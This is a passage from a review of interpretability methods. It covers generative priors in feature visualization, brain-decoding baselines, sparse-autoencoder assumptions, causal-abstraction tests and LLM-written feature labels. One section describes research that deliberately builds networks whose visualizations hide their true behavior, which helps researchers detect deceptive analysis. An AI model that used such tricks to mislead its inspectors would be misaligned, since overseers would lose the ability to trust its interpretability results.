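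In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the generator with both a feature and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the pictures changed substantially. They take this as a warning against adding outside objectives. As in the one-dimensional example, very different pictures activate the same feature about equally, and something other than activation determines which one is produced.

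The guidance strength, β, also matters. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a ball. Strongly activating samples consistently contained a tennis ball, but the surroundings varied. An analyst would label this feature "court" or "ball" depending on β.

### More faithful, or only more readable?

A natural-looking image can be more faithful to how a feature behaves on natural images. The best evidence comes from cases in which unnatural images were misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations were unrelated to their normal behavior. In one, a small added classifier detected whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic visualization. A unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but for synthetic images it passed on the response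 of a different unit, so feature visualization could show a donut. Doing this for the whole last layer of GoogLeNet lowered the share of test photographs classified correctly only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick needed no classifier. It relied on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay inactive at ordinary activation levels and dominate at extreme ones. All 512 units in one layer of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 then produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

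Both tricks depend on inputs that differ from photographs. Neither should work if a prior kept activations within their usual range and made the images so natural that the added classifier could not distinguish them from photographs. This is a reason to use strong priors, but only as a defense against this kind of deception.

Most networks contain no such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. For output units, whose classes are known, they compared the activations that each unit's visualization produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The visualizations scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

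A natural-image prior might do better on this test, and the test would be more informative about EnergyDPS than image quality is. Passing would still not be enough, as Geirhos and colleagues say of their own check. A picture of an ordinary cat would presumably pass for the "cat" unit, even if the unit depended on one patch of fur.

They also proved a limit on what finding a maximum can reveal. For neural networks in general, knowing exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, doesn't guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing the midpoint between the two values, because many different functions share the same highest and lowest points. A better guarantee requires very strong assumptions, for example that the function is a straight line in one dimension. The theorem doesn't rule out the distributional approach, since sampling many images at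 several activation levels gives more information than two extreme points. But it does mean that an analyst can't infer from a more attractive maximum alone how the unit behaves on other images.

People's predictions measure more directly what a visualization conveys. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a unit of GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs that strongly activate the unit. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and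 73% for photographs.

The first experiment had 10 participants and the second, which replicated it, had 23. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing units with especially clear visualizations made no significant difference. The synthetic images clearly carried information about the target model, since 82% accuracy is far above chance.

The comparison favors photographs in that the test questions used photographs from the same collection as the natural reference images. The researchers chose these test photographs from the extremes of activation to make the task as easy as possible. The contents of the collection are also a prior. If a unit responds to something the collection lacks, natural examples can't show it, and participants wouldn't notice because the test questions lack it too. Geirhos and colleagues add that other researchers have found ways to manipulate natural examples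 too.

That study made its synthetic images with regularizers rather than a learned generator, so we can't tell from its result how well a diffusion prior would do. Zhou and colleagues asked raters how clear the shared concept was. Those ratings can't be checked by running the target model, but predictions about which new photographs would activate the feature can.

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that Kamitani and Shirakawa apply to generated images, also limits what realism can add. If information about the target reaches the image only through the recorded data, later processing can preserve or lose that information but can't increase it. A generator may still help by presenting the information in a form people can read, but the extra detail comes from what it learned from photographs in general.

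### Measuring the generator's share in brain scans

Neuroscientists who reconstruct images from brain activity can compare their results with the correct picture, which is not possible in feature visualization. They show a person a photograph, record brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and try to recreate the photograph from the recording. A typical system predicts the photograph's compressed latent from the recording, then passes that latent to an image generator. The brain plays the role of the target model, and the generator supplies the same kind of prior as in EnergyDPS.

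Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much brain signal such systems need in *BrainBits*. They inserted a bottleneck that compresses the recording to a small number of dimensions, retrained the system to make the best use of them, and plotted reconstruction quality against bottleneck size. This is a graded form of signal ablation. They also calculated a floor for each system by training and running it on random noise in place of brain data, and a ceiling by giving the generator the photograph's true latents, as if the prediction from the brain had been perfect.

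One of the systems, Brain-Diffuser, normally uses about 14,000 measurements from the visual areas of the brain. The table shows how it performed with 50 dimensions on four measures of similarity to the original photograph. DreamSim approximates human judgments of similarity, CLIP compares content, SSIM compares local structure, and pixel correlation compares the images pixel by pixel.

| Measure | Floor, from noise | Ceiling, from true latents | Original performance kept with 50 dimensions |
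|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The system achieves a CLIP score of 0.48 with no brain data, so CLIP scores mean little until we subtract this floor. Suppose the full system scored 0.70 and a restricted version scored 0.665. The restricted version would keep 95% of the full score, but noise alone would keep 69%. With the floor subtracted from both scores, the restricted version would keep (0.665 − 0.48)/(0.70 − 0.48), or 84%. The same correction would hardly matter for pixel correlation, because its floor is close to zero.

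The ceiling guards against the opposite mistake of blaming the brain data for the generator's limits. Even perfect latents reach an SSIM of only 0.30, so a low SSIM may come from the generator, and better brain data would not help much.

The floor measures what the generator can do alone, while the bottleneck curve shows how much of the recording the system needs to reach its scores. Since 50 dimensions suffice, either the system left most of the recording unused or using it did not improve the scores. The brain could still have contributed a lot, because 50 well-chosen numbers can carry a lot of information. Mayo and colleagues estimated that the 50-dimensional signal effectively varied in about 16 dimensions, compared with 2,257 for the recordings. Brightness and contrast were already available in very small bottlenecks, while information about the kind of object kept growing with bottleneck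 size.

Mayo and colleagues found the same pattern in language. A system that reconstructs text from brain activity still wrote a fluent story when the recording was compressed to a single dimension. The story was about someone who runs to the bathroom and throws up, but the actual passage was about two newcomers to a neighborhood in Florida. This system scored close to the floor even with the full recording, and Mayo and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish much when scores are that low.

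A floor also has to include every step the researchers perform before they show a result. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) reexamined a system whose developers had generated five images for each photograph and shown the one most similar to it. They shuffled the brain data so that it no longer contained any information about the photographs, then generated five images and chose the best in the same way. The results still looked convincing. Selecting the best image required comparing it with the original photograph, which added information that was not in the brain data.

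The collection of photographs made this easier. Its captions fell into about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the training and test photographs overlapped heavily. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed one group from training, the system often assigned every test photograph from that group to other groups. On a second dataset, designed to avoid such overlap, two systems with text-guided generators did much worse. They also turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes, while an older method without such a generator reproduced the shapes fairly well.

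The cause lies partly in the step before the generator. These systems predict latents with linear regression, and the prediction for a new recording always has the form

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the latents of the training photographs and the weights m depend on the new recording. The output is always a mixture of training examples. If those form a few tight groups, predictions stay near the groups, which Shirakawa and colleagues call *output dimension collapse*. The generator then adds realistic detail to what is little more than a choice of category. Even the true latents gave images with the right content but the wrong appearance, so part of the failure belonged to the generator.

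Kamitani and Shirakawa, who also worked on that study, later turned these observations into a general measure. A detailed, correct-looking image is much less surprising if the generator produces only a few kinds of image, but observers tend to see it as one hit among an enormous number of possible images. The measure, *phantom evidence*, is the logarithm of the ratio of perceived to actual evidence.

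In their illustration, the observer imagines 1,000,000 possibilities, but one output in 50 would look convincing even without any signal. If a genuine result looks convincing 90% of the time, the observer perceives a likelihood ratio of 900,000 when the real ratio is 45. If the researchers make 20 independent attempts and show the best, the chance that at least one looks convincing without any signal rises to 1 − (49/50)²⁰, or 33%, and the real ratio drops to 2.7. Higher resolution increases the number of possibilities the observer imagines, but not the variety of images the system can produce.

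Their account also covers scores computed with the same model used by the method they evaluate. In one reanalysis, which they disclose is partly their own work, images built from predicted CLIP features matched the right photograph 75% of the time when CLIP compared them, where chance is 50%, but were near chance on pixel correlation. Feature visualization is open to the same problem whenever researchers optimize an image for a feature's activation and then use that activation as evidence of success.

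In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct images that people only imagine, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose reporting *neural dependence*, the part of a score that depends on having the right brain data. They calculate it by subtracting the score with brain data from another trial from the score with the right data, keeping everything else unchanged. Dividing that difference by the above-chance score gives the share of above-chance performance that depends on the right data. If a system scores 80% with the right data and 70% with mismatched data, and guessing gives 50%, the share is 10/30, or one third.

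If the mismatched trial belongs to a different category, a system that recognizes only categories still shows a large dependence. With ten equally common categories, such a system would pick the right image out of two 95% of the time from the category alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ask for a mismatched trial from the same category. They have not yet validated the measure on independent data. Of the ten studies they checked, one fully reported a comparison with a null signal and five did so partially.

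Researchers could measure a baseline for feature visualization in the same way, by repeating the prediction task of Borowski and colleagues with images generated for a different feature, ideally a similar one. If people predicted activations almost as well from the wrong images, the general plausibility of the generator's images would account for most of their success.

### The same units under different generators

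The most direct test of a generator's influence is to replace it while keeping the target model the same. Nguyen and colleagues did an early version of this in the 2016 study, visualizing CaffeNet's output units with four generators, each trained to reconstruct photographs from a different layer. The generators for the two earlier layers typically produced images with the same fragments repeated many times, while those for the two later layers produced much more coherent objects. The units were identical, so whether they seemed to represent whole objects or parts depended on the generator.

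The researchers then used one of the later-layer generators for the rest of the paper and concluded that CaffeNet captures a good deal of global structure. Their experiment with cut-up photographs supports that conclusion. They suspected that the earlier-layer generators failed because the search had to adjust many small regions independently. But an analyst who had only an earlier-layer generator would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

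They also compared a learned generator with hand-made priors on CaffeNet's hidden units. The two often agreed on what a unit detects, so those findings depend less on the prior. Faces were an exception, because the learned generator drew human and animal faces badly.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their DINOv3 experiment with a narrower prior, a diffusion model trained on only 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.579 to 0.479 and the NRQM score from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that the prior affects the interpretation and that a narrow one can distort it.

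They reported only image quality for this comparison, so we don't know how often an observer would have labeled the same feature differently. The quality scores could not have shown this, since even the images made with the faces-only prior scored higher than MACO's on both measures, although most of ImageNet is not faces.

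## The forms an explanation is allowed to take

A *hypothesis template*, the form that every candidate explanation must take, limits which explanations a researcher can find, much as an image generator limits which pictures they can see. A loose template requires only that activations break down into a few active features. A stricter one requires each feature to match a concept on a prepared list, or each part of the network to carry out a step of a proposed algorithm. Stricter templates give more specific answers, but the researcher decides more of each answer before examining the network.

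### What a dictionary can represent

Although nobody names an SAE's concepts in advance, its encoder, the part that determines which features are active, works well only if concepts are arranged in certain ways. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out these arrangements for three common encoders in *Projecting Assumptions*. Each encoder first gives every feature a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A ReLU encoder then sets negative scores to zero, a JumpReLU encoder sets scores below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK encoder keeps only the k highest scores.

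With a ReLU encoder, a feature is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network places small objects at 1 on a line, medium ones at 2 and large ones at 3. Any ReLU feature that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or at 3, so no single feature can pick out only the medium objects. JumpReLU has the same limitation. TopK keeps only the most active features for each input, which allows more flexible boundaries, but it works best when concepts lie at different angles from the center. It also uses the same number of features for every input, however complex the concept.

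Hindupur and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data in which clusters of points stood in for concepts. They used the F1 score to measure how well single features matched a cluster. The score is 1 if a feature is active for every point in the cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on clusters that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on clusters that no line could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both kinds. The researchers' own design, SpaDE, activates features according to their distance from learned reference points and reached 1 on both.

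Another experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions within a 128-dimensional space. TopK captured 80% of a cluster's variation only if k was larger than the cluster's number of directions, so k = 8 was enough only for the simplest cluster. The other three types adjusted the number of active features to each cluster.

These clusters had the properties that SpaDE was built to handle. The experiments show that the limitations are real, but not how often they affect the concepts in a trained network. On activations from DINOv2, SpaDE's best features matched image classes more closely than those of the other SAEs, and matched four of the ten classes perfectly. The classes served as the correct answers, but DINOv2 learned without class labels and may divide images differently. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE, and note that it can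 split one concept into several. Their results mean that failing to find a concept with one type of SAE is weak evidence that the target model lacks it.

An encoder's settings can matter as much as its type, and nobody knows the right settings for a real language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20, but 23.4% with k set to 50. A method that sets how often features should be active recovered 100% when its frequencies covered the right range and 3.9% when they did not.

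All these SAEs also build activations by adding up directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with dictionaries that reconstruct activations as weighted averages of points. The difference matters for concepts that form a curve, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A dictionary of directions can capture the circle with a few features that together span its plane, none of which need correspond to a day, while a dictionary of points can place one entry at each day. Two analysts studying the same circle might therefore report different things, one a few abstract axes and the other seven separate concepts.

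### Stable dictionaries and unstable codes

Even if two SAEs trained from different random seeds learned the same dictionary, they could represent the same input with different active features. Suppose both contain the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (3, 1) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and also 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Both descriptions use two features and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but they differ in which second concept is present.

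Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen even with a perfectly stable dictionary. They therefore measured, across seeds, both the similarity of matched dictionary entries and the overlap between the sets of features active for the same input. The overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

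They made three changes to the standard TopK SAE. The first lets a feature contribute a negative amount, so the dictionary doesn't need separate entries for opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that pushes features toward being perpendicular if they are likely to be active together, which leaves fewer ways to describe the same activation. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its choice of features over five steps. The rows of the table show these changes added one at a time.

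| SAE | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap of active features, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, DINOv2 | Overlap of active features, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Each SAE used 40 active features to describe an input. An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 matched between two runs. The best overlap for Pythia-160M was 0.631, or about 31 matching features. On artificial data with a known dictionary, the full set of changes raised the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. On real activations, the same version had the best reconstruction but was the least stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

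The researchers call an SAE identifiable if separate runs agree, and describe this as a minimum requirement for finding a model's true concepts. Agreement isn't sufficient, because a preference built into every run, such as this penalty or the constraint in archetypal SAEs, also produces it. Greater stability also brought no clear gain in usefulness. When the researchers tested how well single features predicted known properties of a text, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

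### Neurons or dictionary features

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but a more recent result suggests that neurons may still be good units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers give as sparse a description as SAE features do, and uses those neurons to trace how a model produces its outputs.

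This result conflicts less with the older view than it seems, because a description can be sparse even if some of its units have several meanings. The GoogLeNet neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars could be one of the few neurons needed to describe a picture of either, but a single label for it would be wrong. The dispute is partly about whether a unit needs one meaning everywhere or only one meaning in each context.

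Neurons belong to the target model, so a researcher doesn't have to train a second network whose seed and encoder affect the result. That is a clear advantage, but choosing neurons also fixes the form of the explanation in advance. If a concept is spread over 50 neurons, an analysis of single neurons would return 50 partial findings and might miss the concept. Sparsity isn't enough to choose between descriptions, because two can be equally sparse and still divide the activations differently.

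### Answers from a list

A researcher who uses a concept list also decides what the features may mean. The best-known example is *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, which uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as an object, a material or a color. For each unit of a vision network, the method finds the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares these regions with the marked pixels for every concept, dividing the area they share by the total area that either covers. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio exceeds 0.04.

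In a made-up example, a unit detects fur. Its strongest activations cover 1,000 pixels, 600 of which belong to dogs. The collection contains 5,000 dog pixels, so the ratio for "dog" is 600/(1,000 + 5,000 − 600), or 0.11. That is well above the cutoff, and if "dog" is the best match on the list, the method labels the unit a dog detector. If someone then adds the concept "fur" and marks 4,000 pixels, 900 of which lie in the unit's regions, the ratio for "fur" is 900/(1,000 + 4,000 − 900), or 0.22. The label changes to "fur" even though the network and its activations have stayed the same.

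The low ratio of 0.11 indicated that "dog" fit poorly, but a reader who sees only the label would miss this. A list can include a "none of these" option, and the cutoff of 0.04 acts as one. It filters out units that match nothing on the list, but not units whose true concept is missing while a related one is listed.

Other methods explain a whole prediction as a combination of listed concepts, for example a bedroom as "bed" plus "lamp". They learn these concepts from a labeled image collection called the *probe dataset*. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues changed the probe dataset while keeping the vision model fixed, and the explanations changed considerably. This test with a counterfactual prior shows that an explanation may describe the model's behavior on one dataset rather than the model in general.

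They also found that many listed concepts were harder to learn from images than the classes they were supposed to explain. A network that recognizes bedrooms easily but lamps poorly is unlikely to recognize bedrooms by their lamps. A longer list would leave out fewer concepts, but people in their studies could make practical use of at most about 32, so a list people can use leaves out most of what a network might have learned.

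### Testing a proposed algorithm

The strictest templates specify how the concepts work together. The researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether the network carries it out. The main framework for this is *causal abstraction*, in which an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Take two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, adds the tens digits and includes the carry. An *interchange intervention* tests whether some part of the network represents the carry:

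1. Choose a base problem, 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and a source problem, 18 + 11, which doesn't.
2. Run the algorithm on the base problem, but replace its carry with the one from the source. The answer changes from 91 to 81.
3. Run the network on the source problem and save the activations that supposedly represent the carry.
4. Run the network on the base problem and overwrite the same activations with the saved ones.
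5. Check whether the network's answer is also 81.

The share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The carry may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually don't swap neurons directly. They use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one or a few coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. High accuracy can therefore mean that the network contains the variable, or that training produced a map that makes the answers match.

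*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if nothing restricts the map, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some setting of each layer's activations produces every possible output. The activations then still contain the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compute the carry itself. When it converts the swapped coordinates back, it can choose activations that make the network give the desired answer, so the researcher credits the network with computation that the map does.

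Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with Pythia language models whose weights were still random. They also aligned it, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task at all.

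Analysts conclude that these models use the name-order algorithm even when they replace a trained network with a random one, so the conclusion depends strongly on their prior. With the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely.

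The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps recovered the algorithm's variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern. It disappeared with flexible maps, which were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. A claim that the third layer no longer represents the variable would therefore need to be limited to linear representations.

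### Counting the explanations that fit

Sutter and colleagues' result concerns very flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found many competing explanations without such maps, in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

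Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that produce the right answers when the rest is removed, and then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

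Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

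These counts include explanations that give the same algorithm but locate it in different neurons. A researcher who only wants to know the algorithm therefore has fewer candidates than the totals suggest, though more than one algorithm still fit the XOR network. The networks are also tiny, and large language models might be different. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

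Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also question why one extra neuron should be enough to reject a different algorithm. Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, its user may not care that others would work equally well. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change an output, but not for a researcher who claims to have found how the network produces it.

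### When a linear map finds the wrong feature

Linear maps are much less flexible, but they can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). Suppose a network contains two numbers, c and d. c is +1 for one concept and −1 for another, but it has no effect on later layers. d strongly affects the output but is always 0 on normal inputs, so neither number carries the concept to the output.

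Now a researcher swaps the activations along the diagonal direction, which combines c and d equally. The base input has (c, d) = (−1, 0) and the source has (1, 0). The difference between them along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the swap changes the base to (0, 1). The output changes because d is now 1. This change happens through a path that the network never uses, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the concept.

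In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that a genuine feature may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. In the example, suppose that d normally changes with c, so the two inputs are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The diagonal is then a natural choice. Swapping along it turns the base exactly into the source, although later layers still ignore c. Ignored directions are therefore not by themselves a sign of an illusion. A genuine feature differs from an illusion in that d already varies with the concept when nobody intervenes. Wu and colleagues also defended the method on practical grounds, since its results let people predict and control the network.

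*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to directions that a network does use, but for something else. The researchers invented a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and one about a woman takes a plural verb. Pythia-1B represents both gender and number, and a linear map could combine the two into what the researchers call a *parasite feature*. Swapping this feature between sentences changed the verb as the false rule predicts, even on sentences held out of training.

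The rule about verbs is harmless because nobody would believe it, whereas the carry in addition is a more plausible hypothesis. The language model Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, but earlier researchers failed to find the carry in it using maps that only rotate the activations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. Interventions using this map changed the model's answers as the algorithm predicts.

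They then removed those two dimensions from the activations. Accuracy on ordinary additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. The model evidently doesn't depend on this feature to add. The feature may still play a small part, since the drop was slightly larger than in the random trials and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. A plot gave further evidence, showing that problems with and without a carry differed in one direction, while moving the activations in a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output.

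### Narrower maps, new inputs and more interventions

One reply to these results is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do, and researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find nonlinear representations. Sutter and colleagues (2025) recommend linear maps if there is independent reason to expect linear features, but find no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow otherwise. The parasite features also show that requiring linearity isn't sufficient protection.

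A second reply is to test the map on new inputs. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from training. A map that had found a real variable for name order should have worked on both. This test can expose maps that memorize, provided the new inputs differ enough from the old ones. It is less effective against parasite features, because a map that joins gender and number should also work on new sentences if the network has consistent directions for them.

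A third reply is to ask more questions about the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two problems. In the first, the template is so flexible that many explanations fit the data, and restricting the template helps. In the second, the network has several pathways that can each produce the behavior, and only further interventions can show which explanation is right. Asking fewer questions never helps, because any explanation that perfectly fits the answers to the full set of questions also fits the answers to any smaller set.

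*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three safeguards. Each variable of the algorithm must correspond to its own separate part of the system. The test penalizes explanations that leave out a real causal influence, and it changes several variables at once to reveal interactions that don't show up when variables are changed one at a time. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map between the algorithm and the system can still pass.

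If several explanations remain after all this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the whole set. For the XOR network, that would mean stating what the 45,500 explanations have in common instead of publishing whichever one the search found first.

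## Language models that label features

Labels in plain language can express far more than a concept list, and a language model can write thousands of them cheaply. A typical labeling pipeline has four steps:

1. Choose a corpus, a collection of text or images, and record the feature's activation on each item. A feature can't reveal a response to anything the corpus lacks.
2. Select activating examples, usually the items with the highest activations. This hides whatever activates the feature only weakly.
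3. Ask a labeling model to describe what the examples have in common. The description also reflects the model's training and its instructions.
4. Give the label to a second language model, the scorer, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the actual activations, but the analyst chooses the test items and the formula.

The target model contributes only the activations. Everything else belongs to the analyst's prior.

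### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the pattern an analyst finds for a neuron can change with the corpus. They looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each pattern was clear enough to label, and an analyst with only one corpus would have had little reason to doubt it.

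Other neurons behaved similarly. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

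Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each corpus occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore often neighbors with a shared topic, even if the direction has no meaning. The annotators also contributed, since one recorded an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

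Some meanings did hold across corpora. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs the study checked, the word became steadily more or less common in all four corpora as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend. The study covered only one model, mostly its last layer, and neuron 221 may respond to all three kinds of sentence. If it does, a label based on one corpus would still describe only one of the three.

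The corpus also determines which features get a label. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 SAE features from Pythia-160M. Of these, 258 were active in their sample of the Pile and 215 in their sample of Wikipedia. Only 143 had ten activating passages in the Pile. An average score therefore leaves out many of the rarest features, unless the analyst accepts labels based on very few examples.

### Correcting for common descriptions

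A labeling model may prefer a description because people use it often, rather than because it fits the feature well. MILAN, the method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, reduces this preference. It chooses the description d that maximizes

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

E is the set of image regions that most strongly activate a neuron. The first probability is the chance that a person would describe those regions with d, and the second is the chance that a person would use d for any neuron. MILAN estimates both with models trained on about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units in seven vision models. The number λ sets the strength of the correction.

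In an invented example, most of the regions show dog fur, but one shows a brown spoon. The table gives the formula's value for three descriptions, using base-10 logarithms.

| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| "dog fur" | 0.15 | 0.001 | −0.82 | −0.22 | 2.18 |
| "a brown spoon" | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −3.00 | −1.80 | 3.00 |

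Without the correction, the generic label "animals" scores highest. With λ = 0.2, "dog fur" scores highest because the images raised its probability 150-fold but only doubled the probability of "animals". With λ = 1, "a brown spoon" scores highest because it is so rare in general, even though it describes the set badly.

By Bayes' rule, p(d | E) is proportional to p(E | d) × p(d), so the formula leaves the prior with a weight of 1 − λ. MILAN uses λ = 0.2, so the prior keeps 80% of its weight. The full correction penalizes common words such as "the" and produces clumsy sentences, so MILAN uses only a partial one. It also chooses from at most 50 candidates that are probable given the images, which would tend to exclude labels like the spoon.

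The correction made MILAN's labels more similar to human descriptions for all four networks in the main comparison. On a scale where identical texts score about 1, the largest gain was from 0.27 to 0.35 and the smallest from 0.30 to 0.31. But the people who wrote those descriptions saw the same top images, so agreement with them doesn't show how a neuron responds to other images.

The correction also can't help when the estimate of p(d | E) is wrong. For example, MILAN gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that, by a person's description, responded to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

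### How stable the scores are

The pipeline that van der Ben and colleagues tested has no such correction. It simply instructs a language model to describe the common pattern in the examples. Besides Pythia-160M, they studied Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model, and they calculated four scores:

- *Simulation* is the correlation between the activations the scorer predicts and the actual ones.
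- *Detection* measures how well the scorer separates activating passages from others, where 0.5 is chance.
- *Fuzzing* shows the scorer passages with some words marked and asks whether the marked words express the feature. Chance is again 0.5.
- *Purity* is high if the passages that clearly express the label are also the ones with the highest activations.

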